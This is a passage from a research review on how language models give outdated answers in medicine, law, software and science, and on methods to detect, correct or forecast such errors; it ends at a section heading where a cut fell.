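An old document and a new one differ in both advice and age. To separate these differences, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they showed each model the old document twice with the same question and answer options, varying only whether the question was dated before or after the advice changed.

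A model that handles dates correctly should choose the old answer for dates before the change and the new one for dates after it. The score is the share of old answers before the change minus the share after it, so 100 points is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference. In two other versions, the prompt also stated when the advice expired, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Date of the question only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a table |
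|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The task itself partly explains the low scores in the first column. A document from 2018 and a question from 2025 don't show whether the advice changed in between, so a model could answer correctly only if it had learned about the change in training. When the document has an expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly.

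In the two large models, the team also copied the internal activity at the question date from the prompt with the earlier date into the prompt with the later date. This moved the models' preference back towards the old answer. Doing the same at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so these models seem to use a general ability to compare values.

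Guideline bodies and search tools could use this result. A publication date alone does little to stop a large model from using old advice, while a notice of the date the advice ended works well. But someone has to add that notice after the guideline changes, and copies of the old advice on other websites won't have it.

### Ranking newer documents first

A search tool can also try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents per reversal. Ordinary retrieval chose the document most similar to the question. The alternative also considered age:

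score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says it replaces earlier advice

When the documents had correct dates, the tool reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. The benefit nearly disappeared when the documents had no dates. When the dates were wrong, the tool never chose the current document.

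More than half of the answers were wrong even with correct dates, probably because the formula measures recency on a scale covering the whole collection, so a gap of a few years between two versions adds little to the score. In an earlier and simpler experiment with correct dates, a rule based on recency reduced overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. Such a rule can fail when the newest page on a subject is a blog post that repeats old advice.

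### Checking an answer after writing it

Another approach is to let the model answer from memory and then check each claim against the guideline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) did this with 160 questions on four European heart guidelines from 2021 to 2025. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that the checker rejected. The researchers ran each of four retrieval set-ups three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

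The team reviewed all 160 distinct claims that the checker rejected and found that 59 contradicted the guideline, 75 were correct, 18 came from other sources, and eight followed a different version of the guideline. Outdated versions therefore seem to explain only a small part of what GPT-5.4 got wrong on these guidelines. The most common real error was a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold.

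Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers, and 35% of those errors arose during correction. But the 1.7% includes only errors that the checker noticed. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five mistakes, from which the team estimates that about 3.2% of all accepted claims are wrong. That would be about 450 mistakes in 1,920 answers, or roughly one for every four, although the five that the physician found were small deviations from the guideline. Checking reduces errors, but more remain than the checker noticed.

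### Forecasting errors for a model that can search

For a model with search, the chance of a wrong answer depends on which documents the tool finds. Let *a* be the chance that it finds the current guideline, and *b* the chance that it finds only an outdated one. Then:

error rate = *a* × (error rate with the current document) + *b* × (error rate with an outdated document) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (error rate from memory)

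Suppose that, on recommendations that have changed, a model is wrong 20% of the time from memory, 10% with the current document and 50% with an outdated one. If a search tool finds the current guideline for 80% of questions and an outdated one for 15%, the error rate is 16.5%, slightly lower than without search. If it finds the current guideline for 55% and an outdated one for 40%, the error rate is 26.5%. In this example, a current document lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points and an outdated one raises it by 30, so search increases errors overall once it finds outdated documents more than a third as often as current ones.

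Search makes a model's training cutoff less important, because the model can find a guideline published last week. A topic's history of revisions may still matter, because each revision can leave another outdated document for the search tool to find. The number of outdated documents that remain depends largely on how the publisher releases revisions. A guideline body that updates its advice at a single web address leaves fewer old copies than one that issues a new document each time, even if both revise their advice equally often.

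The same model can therefore make different errors in two products that use different search tools. A developer can forecast the errors a model makes from memory before release, but to forecast errors in a product with search, the developer also needs *a* and *b* for each topic. A hospital or software company could estimate these by running typical questions through its search tool and checking which guideline versions come back, without testing the model. None of these experiments measured how often an ordinary web search returns an outdated guideline.

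## Tests in law, software and retracted research

Outdated documents overturned models' correct answers in law, software and platform policy as well as in medicine. These fields change in different ways. A court can overrule a precedent in a day. Software developers announce in a dated release that a function is deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. A journal retracts a paper by publishing a notice, but scientific opinion can shift without any announcement. If models make the same errors in all these fields, the cause is probably not specific to medicine.

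### Amended laws

German federal law is a good place to test for outdated answers because every amendment takes effect on a known date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to write 697 questions about such amendments, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. Of these, 115 depend on changes made after November 1, 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

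GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which both have earlier cutoffs, answered from memory, with web search, and with dated retrieval. In dated retrieval, software extracts the date of the events from the question and searches only the provisions in force at that time. The table gives the share of answers that received full marks from a grading model.

| Model and condition | Correct outcome | Correct version of the law |
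|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 with web search | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 with dated retrieval | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 from memory | 24% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search | 63% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with dated retrieval | 87% | 70% |

The 40% overstates what GPT-5.1 knew, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. None of its answers from memory got full marks for legal reasoning. The instructions also complicate the comparison, because they required the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, but the memory condition provided no texts. Claude refused 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did. GPT-5.1 gained little from web search, possibly because searching was optional.

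In law, an old rule can still be the right answer, because a case may depend on the rules in force when the events took place. Another 113 questions tested such cases. From memory, GPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome on 50% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35%. With dated retrieval, they reached 73% and 79%. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points lower (out of 100) on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favor current versions of the rules. Guan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models about older clinical guidelines.

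The kind of legal change also affects how much a model's score drops. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark based on Thai court decisions, found that models lost 0.79 points when they missed a repeal but only 0.25 when they relied on a law that had since changed. This difference resembles the one between reversals and smaller revisions in medicine. No model scored above 6 points, even with the right provisions in its input.

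### Overruled precedents

When the US Supreme Court overrules a precedent, it declares that courts should no longer follow that decision. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested four models from 2023 on such changes by asking what year the Court overruled each of 279 decisions. GPT-4 gave a wrong year for 73% of them, and the other three models for 87% to 98%.

Asking for an exact year is a demanding test, since a model can correctly identify a precedent as overruled without giving the right year. But the models also made up overrulings when the researchers asked for the overruling year of 1,000 decisions that the Court had never overruled. GPT-4 gave a year for 53% of them, and Google's PaLM 2 gave one for all of them. Across all the Supreme Court tasks in the study, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969, which fits the idea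 that text about a decision takes years to build up.

Models can miss a change even when their input states it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full opinions from 236 Supreme Court cases and asked which precedents each one overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them in 73% of cases and GPT-5 in 71%. The median opinion has about 17,600 words and cites many cases that remain valid, and models sometimes named one of these instead. GPT-5 was correct for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of the 17 from before 1882. Gemini's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 65%. Because the models had the opinions in their input, these errors come from misreading the opinions rather than from outdated training text.

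### Deprecated functions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, studied 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each off just before the relevant line, and asked seven models to write that line. Most completions used neither function. Among those that used one, 25% to 38% used the deprecated function, depending on the model.

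The surrounding code made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Models used the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the original programmer had used it, but only 9% to 18% of the time when the programmer had used the replacement. The models could produce both versions and mostly matched the style of the code they were given, much as models follow an outdated guideline in their input.

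Wang and colleagues found fewer uses of the deprecated functions (9,022) than of their replacements (19,103), whereas favorable articles on vitamin E still outnumbered unfavorable ones years after the claim had failed. Old code does persist, though, and earlier research cited in the study found that programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses.

The share of deprecated functions also varied by library. It was below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn but 50% to 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues point out that PyTorch moved many functions to new names without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gives little hint of which name is current. The choice of test code may explain some of the gap, since 42% of the PyTorch examples came from old code, compared with 16% for NumPy. It can't explain all of it, because 45% of the scikit-learn examples came from old code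 and the share of deprecated functions was still low.

These seven models are old, but newer ones have a milder version of the same problem. In the tests by Cipollone and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 to 10 points on changed functions, with the largest gaps in the latest releases.

Strong models can also make errors by favoring the newest information when a task calls for something older. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on writing programs for three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. The model succeeded on 67% of tasks for the oldest version (0.43), 25% for the middle one (1.3) and 82% for the newest (2.0). The paper attributes this pattern to the model often writing code for the newest version even when the prompt names the middle one.

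Developers can try to train a deprecated function out of a model. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of doing this on three small coding models. The best method overall made the deprecated function less probable while also training the model on other code it already wrote. Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it, probably because the model had seen fewer examples of the replacement. This is some evidence that the cutoff matters, although it concerns how hard old code is to remove, not how often the model gives a wrong answer.

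### Retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, without search, the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. All had attracted a lot of attention on social media, and the models' cutoffs were at least nine months later. The models should therefore have had a good chance of learning about the retractions, but they recognised few of them:

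| Model | Retracted articles it recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

The models rarely called an article retracted by mistake. When Thelwall gave them the full text of 34,070 other articles, they did so in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.1%). Many other replies gave no answer or did not follow the required format.

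The instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have hidden some of what the models had learned. They often replied that the text did not mention a retraction, as if they had only searched the abstract for the word. But their correct answers were not lucky guesses, because all three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, and independent guessing at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average. Their explanations were mostly wrong. For a famous paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma 3 gave data fabrication as one reason for the retraction, but according to the official notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

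Models miss separate retraction notices partly because of how they learn. In most copies of an article, the article's own text follows the title and abstract, and nothing there makes the word "retracted" more probable. The notice is a short document published elsewhere, with far fewer copies. A model can learn from it that a journal withdrew a paper without connecting this to the abstract. Thelwall suggests that models either forget the retraction or store it in a way that the title and abstract seldom bring up. In many cases, models may never have encountered the retraction, since Gracia found no mention of it in the training corpus for most of the papers checked.

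The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. The models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine answers, which shows how easily a model uses a warning attached to the paper itself. Labels in training text might not work as well, because here the models only had to read the label in the title.

A language model can also retain a paper's claims after being trained to forget them. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They then trained OLMo 3 7B to forget the answers to one set. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the other, which suggests that the training mainly suppressed particular wordings. The high starting scores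 are little evidence of how many retracted claims the model knows, because Paul and colleagues had kept only questions it could already answer.

### Superconductivity, where the consensus has no date

The changes discussed so far have official dates, but shifts in scientific opinion often don't, so researchers first have to measure what the consensus was. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this for high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have disagreed for decades about how these materials work.

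The team collected 179,538 papers from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini scored each paper's support for nine proposed mechanisms from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and those papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average.

Early papers mostly favored the conventional explanation of superconductivity, in which vibrations of the crystal help electrons pair up. After physicists discovered copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, support split between several mechanisms, many of which are still in dispute. Because the preferred mechanism also depends on the material, a language model that gives the conventional explanation may be right about one superconductor and out of date about another.

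The measured consensus depends on how researchers count. A running total since 1950 preserves much of an old theory's early lead, as a training corpus would, while a count by decade shows changes sooner. Cheng and colleagues also tried weighting each paper's score as follows:

weighted score ∝ score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of each technique in years)

A technique introduced 14 years ago counts about half as much as a new one. This weighting raised support for one mechanism in copper-based materials, in which electrons form a regular pattern of charge. But no independent measure of consensus shows whether the weighted result is more accurate.

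The scores were fairly stable when the team changed the prompt or the scoring model, but the team checked this on only 50 papers, many of which probably supported no mechanism. The scoring models also all came from OpenAI, so they could share the same biases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a citation supports or criticises the earlier paper. The results give a useful overview of the debate, but they aren't yet reliable enough to serve as the correct answers when testing other models.

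### Three features compared

Three features might explain the results: whether a change has a date, whether the old text stays in circulation, and whether the new text identifies what it replaces.

| Field | Date of the change | Old text in circulation | New text identifies what it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Publication date, often years after the evidence | Yes | Sometimes |
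| German statutes | Exact | Yes | The amending law does, but the updated text may not |
| US precedents | Exact | Yes | Yes, within a long opinion |
| Software functions | Release date | Yes, in public code | The deprecation notice does, but new code usually doesn't |
| Retracted papers | Date of the notice | Yes, often without a label | The notice names the paper but offers no new finding |
| Superconductivity | None | Yes | Not reliably |

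These features explain only part of the results. Models answering from memory did badly on both amended statutes and retracted papers, even though these changes have exact dates. The dates are useful mainly for the software around the model, as in dated retrieval, and for researchers who need to know which answer was correct at the time.

Old text stays in circulation in all six fields, so its presence alone can't explain why results differ. The amount probably matters more, but only the software study counted both old and new text, and in that study the surrounding code had a stronger effect than the amount.

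Naming the replaced text also helps less than one might expect. Models often chose deprecated PyTorch functions even though the documentation names their replacements. The correction's position seems to matter more. Models did well when the warning was in the article's title or the surrounding code was up to date, and poorly when the correction was in a separate notice or deep inside a long court opinion.

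The tests are too different to settle this. Recalling a year, completing a line of code and recognising a retracted paper are not equally hard, and the models tested are several generations apart. A fairer comparison would use similar questions in every field, about changes of the same age, and vary only the place where the correction appears.

Medicine has both dated changes, like law and software, and gradual shifts, like superconductivity research. A new guideline has a publication date, but expert opinion may have moved years earlier, as it did on beta-blockers. Scoring papers as Cheng and colleagues did could help date such shifts, but researchers would first need to check the method against medical questions for which the history of expert opinion is already known.

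## Tests of whether outdated answers can be forecast

The forecasting claim is that models give more outdated answers on subjects where the right answer changes often. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing how often clinical guidelines change with how often a model gets them wrong. The closest direct test, by Elbadry and colleagues, uses facts about who holds an office or owns something, which are easier to check because each change has a date. In that test, a fact's history helped only moderately in predicting whether it would change after a model's cutoff.

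### A score based on past changes

The team took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and companies held a position. They turned these into 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026 and put them to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

One way to predict which facts have changed since the cutoff uses only the record of earlier changes:

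*s* = 1 − exp[−*r*(*t* − *c*)]

Here *r* is the average number of times the fact changed per year before the cutoff *c*, and *t* is the time of the question. The score is one minus the survival function for a constant hazard rate, so it estimates the chance that the fact changed at least once between *c* and *t*.

Suppose a football club changed its coach six times in the 12 years before the cutoff. Then *r* is 0.5, and for a question about a date two years after the cutoff, *s* is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. For the same date, *s* would be 15% for a company that changed owner once in those 12 years and 12% for a clinical recommendation with the Spanish sample's average rate of 6.3% a year.

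Elbadry and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a fact that changed after the cutoff than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The change-rate score reached 0.709 on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff. Methods based on the model's confidence averaged at most 0.56 on the full test set. These included the probability of the answer's words, the agreement between repeated answers, and classifiers trained to detect uncertainty or false statements. They did badly because a model that has learned a governor's name from many pages will usually give it just as confidently after an election that its training text doesn't cover.

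The score worked better for some kinds of fact than for others, with an AUROC of 0.81 for coaches, 0.79 for heads of government, 0.72 for chairs and 0.65 for owners. These figures average 0.74, higher than the 0.709 for all the questions ranked together. The difference may arise because larger groups count for more in the combined figure, but the score may also be worse at comparing facts of different kinds than facts of the same kind. That would be a problem in medicine, where a forecast has to compare facts about cancer drugs with facts about vaccines.

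For facts with no earlier change, *r* is zero, so the score is zero whatever the date of the question. The score can't rank these facts against each other, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

The test also covers only changes after the cutoff. The models often named a former holder even when the correct one had already taken over before the cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Wrong former holder, change after the cutoff | Wrong former holder, no change after the cutoff |
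|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 355 | 130 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 104 | 279 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 157 | 335 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 37 | 252 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 127 | 545 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 70 | 362 |

In five of the six models, most of these errors are in the last column, which the change-rate score isn't designed to predict. That column gives an upper limit on the number of outdated answers, because many of the questions are about past years and a model may have named someone who took over later. Still, the newer models make few errors of the first kind, so a forecast for a newly released model would also need to predict the second kind.

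### Reading the model's internal states

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call a drift probe, to predict from these numbers whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. They used 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. They included only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the classifier could have done well just by detecting a late year in the question.

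The classifier reached 0.905 on the questions where the change-rate score reached 0.709, and 0.777 on facts with no earlier change. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with those of similar classifiers for correctness and uncertainty, so it was not simply detecting doubtful answers.

A model may have learned clues that a change was coming, such as the end date of a term. The classifier did best on facts that often appear near a date or a word like "former" in Dolma, the open training corpus. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. Some models may also have been trained on text written after their stated cutoff.

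Training the classifier requires examples of facts that changed after the cutoff, and before release a developer has only those from the few months since the training data ended. The change-rate score requires no such examples, so its 0.709 is a better guide than the classifier's 0.905 to how well a forecast made before release might do.

The classifier also scored lower on kinds of fact it had not been trained on. In a larger set with 18 kinds of fact, it averaged 0.882 when trained on all of them and 0.821 on a kind left out of training. A classifier trained only on the original four kinds averaged 0.785 on the 14 new ones.

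### Identical questions, different cutoffs

The classifier might have learned only to recognize questions about unstable jobs. To test this, the team compared two models on facts that changed after the older model's training cutoff but before the newer model's. Both models received the same prompts, and each model's own classifier scored its hidden states.

The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the pair. Even Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoffs are three months apart, followed this pattern on 99.2% of 128 questions. Since the prompts were the same, their wording can't explain the difference.

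But the two classifiers also differed, because the team had trained each one with labels based on its own model's cutoff. A higher score could therefore partly reflect what the classifier had learned about that period. One comparison also used 985 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, so it may have included facts from the classifiers' training data. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish which aspects of training produce the signal.

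### Checking one answer in five

A forecast is useful if it helps people decide which answers to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could look up 20% of the questions and always found the correct answer to those. The table gives the share of outdated answers that each method caught, averaged over the six models.

| How the system chose what to check | All questions | Facts with an earlier change | Facts with no earlier change |
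|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first word | 45% | 45% | 44% |
| Change-rate score | 49% | 52% | 20% |
| Classifier reading hidden states | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The change-rate score caught more than twice as many outdated answers as random checks, but only slightly more than the model's uncertainty about the first word. The small gap is surprising because this uncertainty barely beat chance at identifying changed facts. The two tests may count somewhat different errors, and a method that ranks questions poorly overall can still put many of those with outdated answers near the top.

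Overall accuracy after the checks was 76.5% with the classifier, 73.0% with first-word uncertainty and 71.7% with random checks. A real search tool would sometimes retrieve an outdated page, so the gains would probably be smaller.

### From office-holders to medical advice

The six models have at most 9 billion parameters, and the team left larger models and medical guidelines to future work. One obstacle to testing medical guidelines is that most recommendations have little history of change. If 6.3% of recommendations changed each year, 53% would show no change in ten years. At 1.6% a year, the rate at which US cardiology panels downgraded or reversed their strongest recommendations, 85% would show no change. All of these unchanged recommendations would get a change-rate score of zero, whereas only 8% of the Wikidata questions did.

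If a recommendation has no recorded changes, a forecaster could instead assign it the average rate of change for similar recommendations. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) proposes a statistical model that does this for databases of facts. A new fact starts with its group's rate, and the model gives more weight to the fact's own history as that history grows.

Karhade also drops the assumption of a constant rate. In this model, the share of facts still current after *t* years is exp[−(*t*/τ)^κ], where τ sets the time scale and κ sets how the risk of replacement changes with a fact's age. The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls with age if κ is smaller and rises if it is larger. With τ at ten years and κ at 0.5, for example, a new fact has a 36% chance of being replaced within two years, but one that has already lasted ten years has a 9% chance of being replaced over the next two.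 The change-rate score would treat both alike if they had the same *r*.

κ was below 1, indicating a falling rate of change, for every group of facts in data from 107 Wikipedia articles and for nine of ten groups in 1,163 simulated patient records. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception. The simulated records may only reflect the rules of the software that produced them. A mix of fragile and durable facts could also produce the falling rate, as it might in the Spanish recommendations. Whether or not it does, knowing how long a recommendation has lasted may improve a forecast.

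*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether classifiers could predict the strength of evidence for a medical claim from a model's hidden states. It used 20,611 claims, with evidence graded from high to very low, and 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers recovered the grade with a median AUROC of 0.718, while the grades the models generated when prompted were no better than chance. Nobody seems to have trained a similar classifier to detect changed guidelines.

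Much of that signal came from the wording of the claims and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatically compiled database of trials, where grades were based on an estimated risk of bias, not an expert panel's judgement. The study did not examine whether advice had changed, but its results suggest that a classifier for outdated medical advice could learn to recognise the style of old guidelines instead of whether they still apply.

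### Judging how often an answer changes

Where no history exists, a model could estimate from the question alone how soon the answer will change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, built the RecencyQA dataset to test this. It has 4,031 general questions in 12 classes based on how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never.

The labels are estimates by a language model. The team asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify each question 13 times and used the most common answer. Graduate students then labelled a sample of 240 questions. Their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time and was within one class of it 81% of the time.

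Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were tested with three prompting methods. Using the best method for each model, they predicted the labelled class for 36% to 52% of the questions, with Gemma 3 27B scoring highest. Counting neighboring classes as correct raised the range to 60% to 81%. These models can therefore often distinguish a fast-changing subject from a slow one, but their estimates are too rough to replace a measured rate, because "a few years" and "many years" are only one class apart and most of the variation between clinical recommendations falls within that difference.

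The speed of change can also vary over time. COVID-19 treatment advice changed quickly early in the pandemic and more slowly later. RecencyQA has 1,121 questions whose class depends on circumstances, such as who leads the Olympic medal table. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of the circumstances for each question, with a different correct class for each description. With its best prompt, the model was right on 47% of the questions for the first description and 45% for the second, but got both right on only 15%. If the two results had been independent, it would have got both right on 21%, so it probably often gave the same class both times.

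These questions are an imperfect test, however. The team treated a question as dependent on circumstances when Llama's 13 labels for it differed, but the differences may only reflect Llama's uncertainty.

### Foreseeing changes to a lymphoma guideline

The rate at which advice changes is not enough to predict which advice will change next, but new trials and drug approvals may help. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such evidence to predict a real revision.

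Onkopedia is the guideline portal of the cancer and blood disease societies in German-speaking countries. In an August 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both with web search, received Onkopedia's 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of cancers of the immune system. The models had to search for new evidence and propose updates. The official revision, whose drafts had remained confidential, appeared in October.

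Two specialists found 30 substantive changes in the revision. They gave a model one point for each change it predicted fully and half a point for a partial prediction. OpenAI's model scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%. A third doctor, who didn't know which model had written which proposal, gave them 38.3% and 35%.

| Part of the guideline | Changes | OpenAI model | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and biology | 3 | 100% | 67% |
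| Diagnosis and staging | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| First treatment | 8 | 44% | 56% |
| Treatment after a relapse | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Special forms and situations | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Radiotherapy | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The models did best on new classifications and drug treatments, where major trials, approvals and international systems are easy to find. They missed new evidence on radiation dose and a change in the use of scans to determine how far the cancer had spread. Each part had so few changes that its percentage is very uncertain.

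Many of the wrong predictions overstated changes in treatment. The models predicted that new drugs would replace an older combination, but the committee listed the new drugs as alternatives. The models also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany. OpenAI's model cited 12 studies that don't exist.

The models in the trial had an advantage over forecasts made at a model's release. They could search for evidence published until two months before the revision, which the committee had been working on since February 2024. The trial therefore measured how well models notice changes already under way, not how well they predict changes years ahead. Forecasting errors is easier in one respect, because it requires identifying only which recommendations are likely to change, not their new wording. The trial did not score this easier task. It also covered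 only one guideline and two models that are now old.

### Predicting which reviews will change

Researchers have more experience predicting changes in the conclusions of systematic reviews. Bashir and colleagues used 63 updates to build a decision tree based on a review's size, its age and the amount of new evidence. *The risk of conclusion change in systematic review updates can be estimated* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2019), a journal article with the same number of updates and changed conclusions, reports weaker results than for that tree. With information about new trials, the method identified 75% of the changed conclusions, and 43% of the reviews it flagged had changed conclusions. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a version with fewer inputs.

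A later study, *A rule-based approach for automatically extracting data from systematic reviews* (2021), used software to extract the inputs from Cochrane reviews. The best of its three methods reached an AUROC of 0.80 on reviews it had not been trained on, but the methods' margins of error overlapped. The most useful input was a coverage score based on the number of participants. In both studies, information about the new trials improved the prediction, but a developer can get it only for trials already published or registered.

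Even a fairly good ranking produces many false alarms when few conclusions change. In the 2019 study, 20 of the 63 conclusions changed, and the figures imply that the method also flagged about 46% of the unchanged reviews. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found only eight changed conclusions in 204 updates. With the same error rates, the method would flag six of those eight reviews and about 91 unchanged ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. Many of the 204 updates added no new trials, and excluding them first would reduce the false alarms.

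Experts may do better with a small amount of new searching. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) tested predictions the team had made in 2009 about nine reviews for a US government agency. The team had searched a few leading journals and asked experts whether each conclusion still held. The agency then commissioned full updates of all nine reviews, including those the team expected to stay the same, so the test could detect missed changes as well as false alarms.

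Of 85 conclusions the team had labelled still valid, 83 were still valid in the update. Of the 42 it had flagged as possibly, probably or definitely outdated, the update clearly confirmed that 22 were out of date. The other 20 had changed only in part or not at all. The method was much better at identifying stable advice than advice that would change. The team also judged its own predictions, and it often had difficulty matching old conclusions to new ones.

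### General predictors of a model's errors

Some researchers try to predict a model's errors on any subject using a program called an assessor. It learns from the model's past successes and failures, then estimates the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by what it demands of a model. The team wrote 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for areas of knowledge such as natural science. A language model rates each question on each scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The team applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models on those questions.

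Each model's results are used to build a profile of its abilities on the same scales. An ability of 4 on a scale means the model succeeds on about half of the questions at level 4. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the profile predicts failure because the question's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

To make more precise predictions, the team trained an assessor on the 18 ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer is to guess. They compared it with a second assessor, a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

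| Questions used for the test | AUROC with the demand scales | AUROC with the trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |

When the team left out whole benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's score fell to 0.75 and the others' scores fell much further. The high scores are also partly due to the wide range of difficulty, from primary-school facts to research-level problems. Predicting which of two similar questions about heart drugs a model will get wrong is probably harder.

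None of the 18 scales measures how old an answer is or how often it changes. The knowledge scales follow formal education, from primary school to graduate study and research. Two questions that need the same medical training can therefore get the same rating, even if one answer has been stable for 50 years and the other changed last month. A scale for how unusual a question is may partly reflect how much text exists about it, but not whether that text is current. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of an error before a model answers, so its predictions also don't directly account for how answers change over time.

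Zhou and colleagues designed the method so that others can add scales. Researchers could add one for how often a question's answer changes, with ratings taken from timestamped records like Wikidata's or, less reliably, from a model's estimates, as in RecencyQA. They could then check whether the new scale improves predictions for questions that are otherwise equally difficult.

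## Building an error map before release: a worked example

An error map is a forecast, made before a model's release, of the topics or questions it is most likely to get wrong. A developer could use the map to choose what to test, and a hospital could use it to choose which answers its staff should check. Published rates of guideline change are enough to build a rough map of where answers are likely to be outdated. The worked example is only an illustration, because some of its inputs are guesses and nobody has compared its results with a real model's errors.

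### No direct test by topic

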